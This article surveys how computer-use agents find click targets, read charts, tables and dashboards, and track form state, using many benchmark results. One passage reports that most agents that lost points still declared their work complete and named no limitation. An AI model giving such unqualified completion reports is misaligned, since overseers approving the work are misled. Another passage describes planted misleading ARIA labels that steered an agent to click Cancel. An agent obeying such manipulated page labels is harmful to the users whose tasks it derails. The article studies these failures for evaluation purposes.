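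Jahin and Parvez conclude that most failures happen because the agent doesn't locate the candidate elements, and that misunderstanding the relation is a smaller problem. Their best evidence is from Claude Opus 4.7, which clicked one of the two candidate elements on only 62 of the 185 checked questions but chose the right one in 60 of those cases.

This conclusion is slightly too simple. In 28% of its failures, Opus 4.7 clicked the reference element itself, as if "click the icon to the right of Save" meant "click Save". Such a click counts as hitting neither element, even though the model found the reference element and failed to apply the relation. In a quarter of the pairs it got wrong, it clicked almost the same spot for both questions.

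Models also missed in different ways on artificial and real screens. On artificial screens, 62–76% of clicks from seven models came close to the target, even when few landed inside it, so poor aim explains many of those errors. On real desktop screenshots, where targets were much smaller, no more than 23% came close, because the models mostly clicked in the wrong area.

Numbered marks on the two candidate elements raised GPT-5's accuracy from 30% to 87%, but Opus 4.7's only from 31% to 40%. These marks reveal most of the answer, because a real agent would first have to find the candidates. Element lists are meant to solve that problem. Asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason step by step made almost no difference, as the model named the relation correctly but still wrote the wrong coordinates.

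Sometimes the right control isn't on the screen. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSWorld-G, a benchmark in which 54 of the 564 examples are impossible requests, such as opening Firefox when no Firefox icon is visible. Of the existing models tested, only Gemini 2.5 Pro ever declined to click. The researchers' own models rarely declined, even after training on more than 2.6 million examples of impossible requests. If Submit is further down the page, a model like this will click something else instead of scrolling.

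### ScreenSpot-Pro, from under 2% to 92.7%

ScreenSpot-Pro has become the standard test of clicking on small targets. Each of its 1,581 examples has a screenshot, an instruction and a box around the right control. A click counts as correct if it falls inside the box. The screenshots come from 23 applications, including design, engineering and scientific software. *GTA1* (2025) gives their maximum size as 3840 × 2160 pixels.

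In early 2025, general-purpose models scored below 2%, with GPT-4o at 0.8%. Fu and colleagues list 57.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 74.8% for GPT-5.5, both clicking directly on the full screenshot. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra without tools such as one for cropping the screenshot. OpenAI's table also lists 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.3% for Claude Fable 5, though the Fable score comes from Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards.

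Some of the early scores were probably too low, since Jahin and Parvez warn that unconverted coordinates severely depress results on this benchmark. But converting the coordinates can't account for most of the rise. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are both recent models from the same company, and GPT-6 Astra misses fewer than a third as many targets as GPT-5.5.

An agent that scores 92.7% still misses about 115 of 1,581 examples. If it missed 7.3% of its clicks in ordinary work, it would get through ten clicks without a miss only 47% of the time. Ordinary work is usually easier than ScreenSpot-Pro, though. Xie and colleagues criticise the benchmark for using extreme resolutions that most people rarely encounter. In ordinary work, an agent that misses can also often try again.

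In other respects, the test is easier than real work. The agent is told which control to click, so it doesn't have to work out whether the claim needs "Submit" or "Save draft". The target is always on the screen and can't move after the screenshot. The test also scores a mistaken click on empty space the same as one on "Delete", although only the second would change anything in a real program.

The test also covers only clicks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found in *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use* that a small share of complex interactions causes a disproportionate share of task failures. Their benchmark, CUActSpot, therefore includes dragging and drawing, and covers text, tables, canvases and natural images. To drag a slider, an agent has to locate both a start point and an end point, and the end point may have no visible control to aim at.

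### Cropping and zooming

The obvious remedy for a small target is to zoom in. If the agent crops a 960 × 540 region from the 3840 × 2160 screen and enlarges it to 1280 × 720, the 24-pixel icon is 32 pixels wide in the image instead of 8, and each pixel of error in the image is only 0.75 pixels on the real screen. The harness converts the model's answer to screen coordinates by multiplying it by 0.75 and adding the position of the crop's top left corner. Omitting the corner's position would cause another conversion fault.

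The difficulty is choosing where to crop. *Visual Test-time Scaling for GUI Agent Grounding* (2025), an early version of the method, used four fixed crop shapes, such as half the width and half the height. Pink stars marked the points the model had already tried, and the prompt included an instruction to look elsewhere. Other methods zoom in around the model's first click, which fails if that click was far from the target.

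GUI-Lens lets the model choose which region of the screen to enlarge and at what scale. First, text recognition and a detector produce a list of labels and controls with their positions. In each of up to eight rounds, the model then either picks a region to enlarge or proposes a click. The harness marks each proposed click on the image and prompts the same model to check whether it fits the instruction. If the model rejects the click, the search starts again from the full screen.

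Fu and colleagues tested this on ScreenSpot-Pro with six general-purpose models:

| Model | Largest image accepted | Direct click | With GUI-Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.24 megapixels | 74.8% | 87.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2,000 pixels on the long side | 57.4% | 82.3% |
| MiniMax-M3.1 | 4.07 megapixels | 45.9% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.81 megapixels | 26.6% | 72.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 6.21 megapixels | 18.3% | 77.5% |
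| Gemma-4-31B | About 0.65 megapixels | 7.5% | 69.5% |

Gemma-4-31B gained the most, which makes sense because it receives a 3840 × 2160 screenshot shrunk to less than a tenth of its pixels. But GPT-5.5 can take the whole screenshot at full size and still gained 13 points, so restoring lost detail isn't the only benefit.

Cropping improved accuracy the most. On 300 examples, GPT-5.5 scored 88.7% with the full system and 78.3% without cropping. Removing either the list of labels or the checks lowered its score by less than two points. Weaker models benefited more from the extra help, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 14 points without the list.

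Zooming in takes extra time and model calls. Allowing GPT-5.5 up to two crops, without checks, raised its accuracy by 10.3 points but took 27% longer than a direct click. Adding the checks and allowing four crops gave the best accuracy. Reducing the limit to two crops, with checks, lowered accuracy by only a third of a point and took about a quarter less time. Zooming before every click also gives the page more time to change before the agent acts.

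In a separate comparison of eight models, Fu and colleagues found that the benefit of zooming fades as a model's accuracy without it approaches 80%, a level GPT-6 Astra has already passed. Zooming also helps less with controls that have no text. Even with GUI-Lens, GPT-5.5 hit 94.2% of text targets but only 77.8% of icons, perhaps because enlarging an unfamiliar icon doesn't make its function clear.

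The evidence from complete tasks is encouraging but less direct. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 and GUI-Lens scored 86.8% on OSWorld's browser, operating-system and multi-application tasks, while Pointer Agent, which uses the same model, scored 78.6%. The two agents may differ in more than how they aim their clicks.

On ordinary screens, zooming in can help only slightly, and a poorly chosen crop can lower accuracy. On OSWorld-G, whose screenshots are 1920 × 1080 or smaller, GUI-Lens raised MiniMax-M3.1's accuracy by only 1.5 points, from 81.8% to 83.3%. ZoomClick, an earlier zooming method, lowered the accuracy of all three models that Fu and colleagues tried it on, including GLM-5.3-Flash, which fell from 68.0% to 43.5%.

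## Do bounding boxes and interface structure make clicking safer?

Even after zooming in, the model has to write a pair of coordinates. Alternatively, the harness can draw a numbered box around each control, let the model answer with a number such as 14, and click the centre of that box. If the boxes are accurate, the model can't miss the Submit button by five pixels. But it can still pick the wrong number, and the click then lands on another control, whereas a near miss with coordinates often hits blank space.

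### From numbered pictures to element lists

Jianwei Yang and colleagues at Microsoft proposed this method, called Set-of-Mark prompting, for vision-language models in 2023. They used segmentation software to divide a picture into regions, drew a mark on each one, and had OpenAI's GPT-4V refer to regions by their marks. Microsoft researchers applied the idea to screens in OmniParser, released in 2024. It combines a detector for clickable regions with text recognition and a model that describes icons, so it needs only a screenshot.

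If the program exposes its structure, the agent doesn't need a detector, because the browser or operating system already has the positions of most controls. The numbers don't have to appear on the picture either. Agent Browser, a tool from the web company Vercel, reduces the accessibility tree to a compact list of element references, according to the developer blog LogRocket. The model then names a reference, much as it would with Playwright's e12.

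No single method of locating click targets was dominant by January 2026. Of the 40 open-source agents that Shao and colleagues examined, 38% relied mainly on coordinates taken from the screenshot, and 15% added a detector, text recognition or a separate grounding model. Another 23% relied on accessibility or similar trees, and 25% on the DOM or on methods built for a particular task. Better models have since weakened the case for drawing numbered boxes on screenshots. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro by outputting coordinates itself, without boxes to choose from.

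### How boxes fail

If the detector misses the tick box that confirms the receipts, the model has no number for it. If the harness accepts only numbers, the model then has to choose a neighbouring control or give up.

A detector can also put one box around two controls. Suppose "Save draft" runs from x = 900 to 1000 and "Submit" from 1010 to 1110. The centre of a box around both is at x = 1005, in the gap between them, so the click does nothing. If Submit were twice as wide, the centre would be at 1055, and the agent would press Submit even if it had meant to save a draft. In a dense table, the numbered labels may cover text the model needs to read, or overlap so that it can't tell which number belongs to which cell.

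The model may also give a number that doesn't match any item on the screen. Shao and colleagues found that AppAgent, a smartphone agent, tried to tap item 70 on a screen with only 66 detected items, and the program crashed with an index error. This is one of the safer failures, because a harness can check the number against its list before acting. If the screen had contained 75 items, the agent would have tapped a real control.

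LaVague, a web agent, had the opposite problem. It rejected a valid control because something covered the centre point, although other parts of the control could still be clicked. The rule is meant to stop clicks from landing on whatever covers the control. A better harness would test several points inside the box and click one where the intended control is on top. Even then, the visible box may not match the area that responds to clicks.

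Shao and colleagues found faults in matching a target to an element or position in 38% of the applications, and faults involving nonexistent targets or false reports of completion in 33%. Both categories cover more than numbered boxes, so the percentages don't measure how often the boxes fail.

Boxes from an accessibility tree can also make clicks less accurate. *A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) describes a common text version of the tree that gives each control's top left corner and size. If the Submit button's corner is at (1060, 790) and the button is 96 pixels wide and 34 high, the model has to add half the width and half the height to reach the centre at (1108, 807). A model that copies the corner coordinates clicks the corner of the button. The paper's own system gives the model the centre instead.

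### What structure adds, and what it leaves out

An accessibility tree can contain facts that are uncertain from a screenshot, such as whether a greyed-out Submit button is disabled. Some controls also accept commands without a click. If a macOS button supports the AXPress action, for example, an agent can press it through the accessibility interface instead of clicking a point on the screen.

But the quality of the tree depends on how the program was written. web.dev's *Build agent-friendly websites*, a guide from Google, gives the example of a developer using styling and a script to turn a generic page element into a button. An agent reading the DOM may not recognise it as a button, while an agent looking at the screenshot can find the button but may not know what it does.

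Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, measured how often names are missing on 49,822 Android screens from AndroidControl, a 2024 collection of recorded tasks that researchers use to train and test phone agents. Of the elements that needed a description because they displayed no text of their own, 43% had none. The figure for input controls, such as text fields, tick boxes and switches, was 73%, or 69% if the hint text inside a field counts as a name. Some of the unnamed elements may be decorative images that need no description, and an agent can sometimes work out a field's purpose from the text beside it. Still, when an agent fills in an expense claim, wrong guesses about input controls do the most harm.

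In the same data, trees also mislabel what is clickable. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched recorded taps to elements, and in 18% of the matched taps, the tree marked neither the element nor anything containing it as clickable. A harness that numbered only entries marked "clickable" would have left those targets out.

Benchmarks may make interface trees look more useful than they are. In the recorded tasks, tappable graphics without text were 9 percentage points more likely to have descriptions if people used them than if they were merely present on the screens people visited. An agent tested on such tasks therefore gets better-labelled targets than it would if it chose controls at random.

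Sometimes an element is missing from the interface structure altogether. The developer of Charlotte, a browser tool for agents, reports on wshoffner.dev that its search returned nothing for text and line numbers that were in the DOM but not in the accessibility tree. The developer added a second search that reads the DOM directly and labels its results as coming from there. Controls drawn on a canvas are harder to recover, because the DOM may contain only the canvas. In the video editor CapCut, Liu and colleagues found usable entries for menus and export controls, but the timeline and clip-trimming handles required the screenshot.

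### A Cancel button with the wrong label

A wrong name for a control can be worse than no name. Web developers can add ARIA labels, which name controls for screen readers and can replace the visible text in the accessibility tree. *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026) reports a test in which the web firm Merj put misleading ARIA labels on two buttons and told agents to save a document. One agent clicked Cancel first in all 25 of its runs.

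That result shows how consistently an agent can follow a bad label, but not how often such labels occur on real sites, since Merj planted these. Zecchini also warns that results can change with the next model version. Still, the risk extends beyond test pages, because the ChatGPT Atlas browser uses ARIA labels and roles to interpret pages, according to OpenAI's guidance for website owners, quoted in *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO* (Roselli, 2025). A careless label can now mislead agents as well as people using screen readers.

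An agent that worked only from pixels would never receive the bad label. An agent that received both pixels and labels could detect the mismatch, but only if the model or harness compared the label with the visible text.

### Tactile: structure first, pixels when needed

Liu and colleagues built Tactile, a set of tools that existing agents can call, to combine these sources. It works best on macOS. When the agent requests an application's state, Tactile reads the accessibility tree and can add recognised text and parts of the screenshot. It converts all positions to one coordinate system and merges entries that seem to refer to the same control. The model receives a ranked list of candidates, each with its name or text, state, position, possible actions and source.

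How the agent acts on an element depends on the source of its information about that element. If a button has a usable tree entry and supports a direct press, Tactile presses it directly. If the only good evidence is visible text, it clicks the centre of the text. For canvases, remote desktops and unlabelled icons, it falls back on the screenshot. After an action that changes something, it looks again for a specific sign of success, such as a dialog closing or a field taking a new value.

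The ranking is necessary because trees can be very long. In one trial, which involved scheduling a Zoom meeting, Tactile kept 52 candidates from the first screen, but the count rose to 412 elements with the scheduling dialog and 468 with the date picker open. A short list is easier for the model to use, but the filter may remove a control that the task requires later.

Tactile raised the success rate of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from 41.1% to 50.0% on desktop tasks in the style of macOSWorld, a benchmark for Macs. The rate rose from 45.2% to 55.3% on tasks whose main controls had useful accessibility data, and from 27.8% to 33.3% on tasks with poor data. The smaller gain on tasks with poor data suggests that interface structure matters, but Tactile also added text recognition and a routine for checking results, so we can't attribute the whole gain to structure.

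A second comparison, on 96 tasks, is much weaker evidence:

| Agent | Without Tactile | Best of three settings |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 38.5% | 50.0% |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 43.8% |
| OpenCode | 33.3% | 40.6% |
| Goose | 41.7% | 43.8% |

For each task, the right-hand column takes the best result from one setting without Tactile and two with it, so the score can't fall below the baseline, and luck alone would tend to raise it. For example, an agent with an independent 40% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in three attempts 78% of the time. Real tasks differ too much in difficulty for luck to raise the score that much, but a fair comparison would also give the agent three attempts without Tactile. Liu and colleagues describe the figures as an upper bound.

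The Tactile paper also lists stronger consistency checks between the interface tree, recognised text and visual evidence as future work. Until those are added, Tactile could still miss a misleading label on a Cancel button.

### Pixels, structure or both?

Takeshita and colleagues made the clearest comparison of the two inputs by giving the same open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, different views of 358 OSWorld tasks. The agent had 15 steps per attempt and passed a task if either of two attempts succeeded. The last column shows their cleaned-up tree, which separates pop-ups from the background, removes duplicates, shortens long text and groups controls by region.

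| Tasks | Number | Screenshot | Tree as text | Cleaned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 44 | 4.5% | 18.2% | 25.0% |
| Thunderbird email | 15 | 0% | 26.7% | 46.7% |
| LibreOffice Calc spreadsheets | 46 | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| Several applications | 93 | 10.8% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| All 358, including other applications | 358 | 7.0% | 15.6% | 20.7% |

The tree more than doubled this model's overall score, but it made no difference on tasks that involved several applications. Cleaning cut the input to 22% of its original length and helped further, though none of the three cleaning stages improved the overall score on its own. The researchers wrote the cleaning rules by hand for the applications in the benchmark, so the benefit may not carry over to other software, such as a company's expense portal.

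In one flight-booking task, a privacy dialog blocked the page. With the screenshot, the agent recognised the dialog but kept clicking in the wrong place until it ran out of steps. With the ordinary tree, which listed the dialog alongside the page behind it, the agent tried to use controls it couldn't reach. With the cleaned tree, which put the dialog in a separate group, the agent got past it.

*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) also found that trees generally beat screenshots. Its agents, which used models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, handled insurance paperwork in simulated hospital and insurer systems. But every control in the simulated tree had a clean, stable identifier, which the paper notes real portals typically don't expose.

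The advantage largely disappears with newer models on harder software. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional engineering programs, compared a screenshot alone with a screenshot plus a tree on 100 tasks. With the tree, Kimi K3 improved, Gemini 3.7 Flash got worse, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 29.8 to 29.1 on a 100-point scale. GPT-5.6 Sol earned some credit on eight tasks where it had scored zero, but dropped to zero on eight others. All three models needed fewer turns with the tree but cost 51% to 148% more to run. A tree can help an agent find the command for cutting a hole, but the agent still has to choose the right part, position and direction.

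The agent in *Building Browser Agents* (2025) combined the inputs, using tree snapshots and requesting images selectively. It completed about 85% of the 53 browser challenges in WebGames, compared with roughly 50% for earlier agents and 95.7% for people. It also had better tools and prompts than the earlier agents, so the mix of inputs may explain only part of its improvement over them.

Interface structure seems to help most when the model often clicks in the wrong place and the software has good labels. In the GUI-Lens tests, for example, the weaker model lost far more accuracy than the stronger one without the list of labels and controls. None of these comparisons covers the strongest models of late 2026 on ordinary office forms, where an interface tree might still keep a model from confusing one field with another.

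Interface structure is usually the better starting point for a well-labelled web form, because the agent can select a tiny tick box by name and read its state directly. The agent needs pixels for a chart, a drawing or a video timeline. Shao and colleagues found that agents using only screenshots had more trouble observing and acting, while those using only structure more often mistook a page snapshot for evidence of progress.

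Using both the screenshot and the tree makes most sense when a wrong click would have serious consequences. In the expense errand, the agent could read the chart from the screenshot and fill in the form through the tree. Before pressing Submit, the harness could compare the button's name in the tree with the text on the screen and stop if they didn't match. That check would catch a Cancel button labelled "Submit", and it needs both inputs only at the final click, which limits the extra processing.

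## How do agents misread charts, tables and numbers on a screen?

The agent has to read a bar in a chart to get the travel total for the expense claim. This takes several steps, which people do almost without noticing, and a mistake in any of them produces a wrong number.

### From the height of a bar to a number

Suppose the dashboard's chart has a group of bars for each quarter, with one colour each for travel, training and equipment. The vertical axis runs from 0 to 500, in hundreds of dollars. The agent has to find the axis and its unit. If it overlooks the word "hundreds", it reads $48,200 as $482, and if it assumes thousands, it reads $482,000. It also has to match the travel colour to the legend, which is harder when two categories have similar shades of blue. In a line chart, it has to follow one line without switching to another where they cross.

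The agent then has to convert height to value. If the axis is 400 pixels tall, each pixel stands for 500 / 400 = 1.25 units, or $125. A total of $48,200 is 482 units, so the bar should be 385.6 pixels tall. If the browser draws it 386 pixels tall, even a perfect measurement gives $48,250. To get the exact figure, the agent needs a printed label or the small box that many dashboards show when the pointer rests on a bar.

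Misjudging a gridline matters much more than being off by a pixel or two. If gridlines are 100 units apart, an agent that takes the 400 line for the 300 line will read the bar as 382 and report $38,200, an error of 100 units, or $10,000.

Some charts use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances multiply the value instead of adding to it. If such an axis runs from 10 to 1,000, the halfway point is 100, because 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 are both tenfold increases. For a point at a fraction f of the way up:

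logarithmic axis: value = 10 × (1,000 / 10)^f, which gives 100 at f = 0.5

linear axis: value = 10 + f × (1,000 − 10), which gives 505 at f = 0.5

An agent that mistakes the logarithmic axis for a linear one therefore reads a value five times too high.

### From CharXiv to Chartography

CharXiv, a 2024 benchmark with 2,323 charts from scientific papers, asks descriptive questions about a chart's basic elements and reasoning questions that combine several of them. *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 84.5% on the descriptive questions and 47.1% on the reasoning ones. By July 2026, the best model had reached 93%.

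High CharXiv scores probably overstate how well models read unfamiliar charts. Mercor, a company that sells training data and evaluations, runs an extended version of the benchmark. Four models that score 92–95% on the original get about 83% on the extension. The new questions may be harder, or the models may have been trained on the public ones.

Models can also score well by reading the text on a chart instead of measuring its bars, lines or other marks. Garre and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, ChartBench, on which accuracy fell sharply when the charts had no printed values. People have less trouble with visual questions. On ChartMuseum, another chart benchmark, they answer 93% of all questions correctly and 98.2% of those that depend mainly on looking at the chart. The best model scored 86% overall in July.

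Garre and colleagues at the data company Surge AI built Chartography to be harder. Its 100 charts include survival curves, contour maps and candlestick charts of share prices, and professionals who use such charts wrote the questions. For about half the questions, the experts set a range of acceptable answers to suit the precision of the chart. Each model answered every question 20 times, without tools for cropping or zooming. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score, 45.0%.

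By late November, the Chartography leaderboard on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page listed 71.6% for Gemini 4 Argon, 71% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Garre and colleagues kept a question only if at least one leading model had failed it. This leaves out easy questions, so the best models' error rate of more than a quarter can't be assumed to hold for ordinary charts.

Their analysis of the July models shows which questions were difficult:

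- Thin or faint marks. In a flow diagram, every model found the largest flow into a sector and missed the three thinner ones beside it.
- Positions between labels. Models often chose the right curve but read a peak two gridlines too low, misjudged the interval between ticks, or treated a nonlinear scale as linear.
- Three-dimensional surfaces. No model used the projected gridlines that trained readers rely on, and the answers scattered widely.
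- Unwritten rules. An engineering chart gave the length of the stone apron needed below a drainage pipe, but the flow in the question was too low for the plotted curve. Engineers would use the curve's lowest value, which leads to a width of 30 feet. One model extended the curve, invented a formula and answered 44.

Higher reasoning effort raised the scores of 11 of the 12 models that Garre and colleagues tried at two settings, with a median gain of 4.5 points. But in their longer answers, the models often reasoned from a misread value instead of rechecking the chart.

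Tools for inspecting the image don't remove the problem either. *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gave models 161 questions about scientific images, along with tools for running code and examining the images. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score in November, at 64%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only one percentage point higher, at 60%.

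### Charts that mislead

An agent that compares bar heights without reading the axis can greatly overestimate the difference between two values, even when the chart's data is correct. If the axis starts at 400 instead of 0, a bar for 480 is four times as tall as a bar for 420, although the value is only 14% higher.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*, tested whether misleading charts change what an agent does. They built 140 pairs of web tasks. In each task, the agent reads a dashboard, then picks an option in a form, such as which region gets priority, and submits it. The tasks in each pair are identical except that one has a clean chart and the other a misleading one. The misleading chart suggests one of the wrong options.

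| Model | Success, clean chart | Success, misleading chart | Success on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 54.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 51.4% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 36.4% | 34.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 76.4% | 28.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.7% | 45.0% | 34.3% |
| Average of 13 models | 77.4% | 43.2% | 39.6% |

Chance can't explain much of the drop. Across the 13 models, 689 task pairs went from success with the clean chart to failure with the misleading one, while only about 67, estimated from the averages, went from failure to success. In 616 of the 689 failures (89%), the agent submitted the option that the misleading chart suggested.

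Agents sometimes caught the mistake before submitting. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 first selected "Groundwater". It then listed surface water at 41.2% and groundwater at 29.8%, changed its selection and submitted the right answer.

A general warning about misleading charts raised the average success of six models on the misleading tasks only from 40.8% to 45.6%. GPT-5.5 improved a lot, but several other models barely changed or got worse. Li and colleagues also gave a GPT-5.4 agent a written procedure for checking chart evidence. The agent then succeeded on 20 misleading tasks it had previously failed, but failed 17 it had previously got right.

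*ChartAttack* (2026) found that misleading charts lowered the accuracy of 19 models by 17.2 points on average. It's less clear which distortions lower accuracy the most. Cut-off axes and logarithmic scales were effective at misleading models on one set of charts but caused only modest drops in accuracy on two others.

More elaborate remedies seem to work better, at least for answering questions. ChartCynics, a framework described in *Navigating the Mirage* (2026), raised the accuracy of o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, from 55% to 72% on 305 questions without extra training. Redrawing the chart alone didn't help the smaller model Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 44% with redrawn charts and 46% without. These tests only scored answers, so they don't show whether an agent would submit fewer incorrect forms.

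### Live dashboards and dense tables

On a dashboard, the figure an agent needs may not be visible yet. For example, the agent may have to choose the third quarter in a filter, click a bar and read a second chart that changes in response. If it misses the filter, it can read the chart correctly and still report the total for the whole year.

*DashAct* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 348 questions about 142 real dashboards, which the agents saw only as screenshots. The best performer, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, carried out 70.9% of the key interactions the researchers had marked, such as setting a filter, but answered only 51.7% of the questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 carried out 65.1% of the interactions and answered 47.7% of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell sharply when a question needed two key interactions instead of one. The tests didn't include the strongest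 models of late 2026, which would probably do better.

An agent that fetches the data behind a chart instead of looking at the chart can still get the wrong answer. One task in *CocoaBench* (2026), a benchmark of general digital agents, was to find the month with the highest profit margin on a dashboard made with Tableau, a data analysis program. The agent, Codex, pulled the raw data with a script, never looked at the dashboard, and answered May, at 26.0%. The dashboard showed March, at 15.3%. According to the benchmark, Tableau had combined the raw figures in ways that appeared only in the finished chart.

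A table prints every value, but the agent still has to find the right cell. If it reads one row too low, it can copy a legible number from someone else's claim. *WildTableBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 928 questions about 402 screenshots, scans and photographs of real tables. Of 21 models from early 2026 or before, Gemini 3 Pro scored 67.9% and none of the others reached 50%. For nearly all the models the researchers examined closely, most errors came from looking in the wrong place or misreading the cell, not from faulty reasoning afterwards.

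Huang and colleagues also asked models about 2,489 single cells in 50 spreadsheet images. Models were generally most accurate near the top left and got worse further down and to the right, although several improved slightly in the bottom rows. This weakness matters for office work because totals often sit at the end of a row or column.

Questions about colour were often the hardest. Kimi K2.5 identified colours correctly in 66.7% of questions but counted the cells of a given colour correctly in only 27.5%. An agent has to read colour when, for example, a manager marks disputed expenses only by colouring them yellow.

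Accuracy also fell as questions required more cells. Gemini 3 Pro got 83.7% of one-cell questions right and 57.3% of those that needed more than 30 cells. If it had an independent 83.7% chance of reading each cell correctly, it would get a 30-cell question right less than 1% of the time. Its misreadings must therefore cluster in particular images or questions, so a few correct spot checks on one table are weak evidence that it will read the next one correctly.

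### Fifty-two office tasks

The newest results come from Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (8 December 2026), which reports on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agent gets a short brief and some files, which it has to edit using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, with no accessibility tree or direct access to the files. A program then checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit.

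GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. Artificial Analysis tried several ways to make the tasks harder, but none produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use.

The agents' main weakness was reading the screen. In an audit of seven models, misread screens accounted for 48% to 100% of each model's lost points. The agents could nearly always operate the programs, and five models, including Terra, Opus and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving.

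Most of the points the leading models lost were on two tasks in which the agent has to follow a drawn line. Opus lost points only on these two tasks, which also caused over nine tenths of Astra's losses and over four fifths of the losses for Terra and Sol. With the two tasks left out, Opus had a perfect score and the other three models reached at least 99.5%. Opus lost 2% overall, so it must have missed roughly half the available points on the two line tasks. An agent also has to trace lines to read a crowded line chart.

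These scores are much higher than the best full-completion rates on OSWorld 2.0, partly because they include partial credit and the office tasks are simpler. Operating Excel in a browser can fairly be called solved, but agents still can't reliably decide what belongs in the spreadsheet.

The agents seldom mentioned their mistakes. The prompt told them to finish once they believed the work was complete. In 349 (87%) of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported that the work was done and named no limitation. An agent that has misread a number usually has no reason to think anything is wrong, so it need not be trying to deceive anyone. But its report is a poor guide for whoever has to approve the work.

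Artificial Analysis also ran the same tasks without a browser, giving the models the same briefs and files, along with tools to run code, view an image and finish the task. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher than in the browser, at a third to a half of the cost. An attempt cost $0.087 with code and $0.17 in the browser for Terra, and $0.94 and $2.90 for Opus. On a separate set of 25 long banking tasks, the savings were larger, at about 80% for Terra and 90% for GPT-6 Luna.

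A script reads cell C5 from the file as characters, so it can't mistake an 8 for a 3. It also doesn't need a new screenshot after every few actions, which partly explains the lower cost. When the agent has the file, code is the better choice for this kind of work. The agent still needs the browser when the figures are in a web portal or dashboard that offers no export.

### When a misreading becomes data

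If a chatbot misreads the travel bar, it writes "about $43,200" in a reply. The employee can see that the figure is an estimate, may have the chart open, and still has to decide whether to use it. An agent that makes the same mistake types 43200 into the Amount field. The number then looks the same as one an accountant copied from a receipt, because nothing in the field shows that a model estimated it from a chart.

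The error can then spread if the finance system adds the claim to the department's spending total and next year's budget starts from that total. Correcting the claim may not correct the total or the budget.

An agent that reads $48,200 correctly on the dashboard may still have only a vague record of it by the time it reaches the form. *OS-Omni* lists forgetting copied values among the common failures of agents that work from screenshots alone, especially when a task involves several applications.

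Checking the agent's reasoning may not help much. Garre and colleagues found that many wrong answers combined the right curve, formula and procedure with one misread value, which makes the mistake easy to overlook. In the expense errand, the record would show that the agent opened the correct dashboard, chose the third quarter, found the travel bar and entered the value it read in the correct field, so the employee would have to look at the bar again to find the error.

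Having the agent repeat the task can miss a misreading, because the agent may give the same wrong answer each time. For four of the models that Artificial Analysis tested, between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong in every attempt. A better check is to get the number another way, such as from a data export or from the exact value that appears when the pointer rests on the bar. If neither is available, the agent can add its readings for all four quarters and compare the sum with a printed annual total. A reading of $43,200 would leave the sum $5,000 short.

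## Why do agents lose track of what a form contains?

An agent can read $48,200 correctly, type it into the right field and still file a wrong claim, because a form holds more than the latest screenshot shows. Pressing Submit sends the value of every field, including those the agent never touched. For example, the currency may default to euros, or a "Charge to client" box further down the page may already be ticked.

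Some of the form's state affects what the agent must do next. The page may have marked the date as invalid in red text that is now out of view. It may add a required field, such as the client's name, only after someone ticks "Charge to client". The values on the screen may exist only in the browser until the agent presses Save. *OS-Omni* notes that people cope well with hidden save states, but agents remain unreliable when success depends on confirming that a file was saved or exported.

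The model has to work out the form's state from screenshots and its record of past actions. That record can be misleading, because an entry like "clicked the receipts box" reads the same whether the click ticked the box, unticked it or missed it.

### Tick boxes and switches

Clicking a tick box reverses its state, so an agent that wants a tick should click only if the box is empty. *See, Think, Act* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents do this, using phone screenshots. Each switch was paired with two instructions, such as "turn on notifications" and "turn off notifications", so that one required a click and the other required leaving the switch alone.

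GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each got less than 40% of the 8,184 test examples right. Poor aim explains much of this. When a switch needed a click, the three models nearly always chose to click but hit it only about 20% of the time. All the agents tested also tended to click regardless of the switch's current state.

Telling open models to check a switch's state before clicking made little difference. Training worked better. Wu and colleagues taught four models to identify the current state, work out the desired one and click only if the two differed, which improved accuracy by over 30%. Other models had produced the test's state labels, and a manual check found only 91% of them correct, so the test can't reliably measure very high accuracy.

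Models have since become much better at hitting small targets, which makes unnecessary clicks more harmful. A click that misses a ticked box usually does nothing, but an accurate one removes the tick. An agent can avoid the problem by setting the box to "true" through the browser instead of clicking it.

### Dropdowns, suggestions and dates

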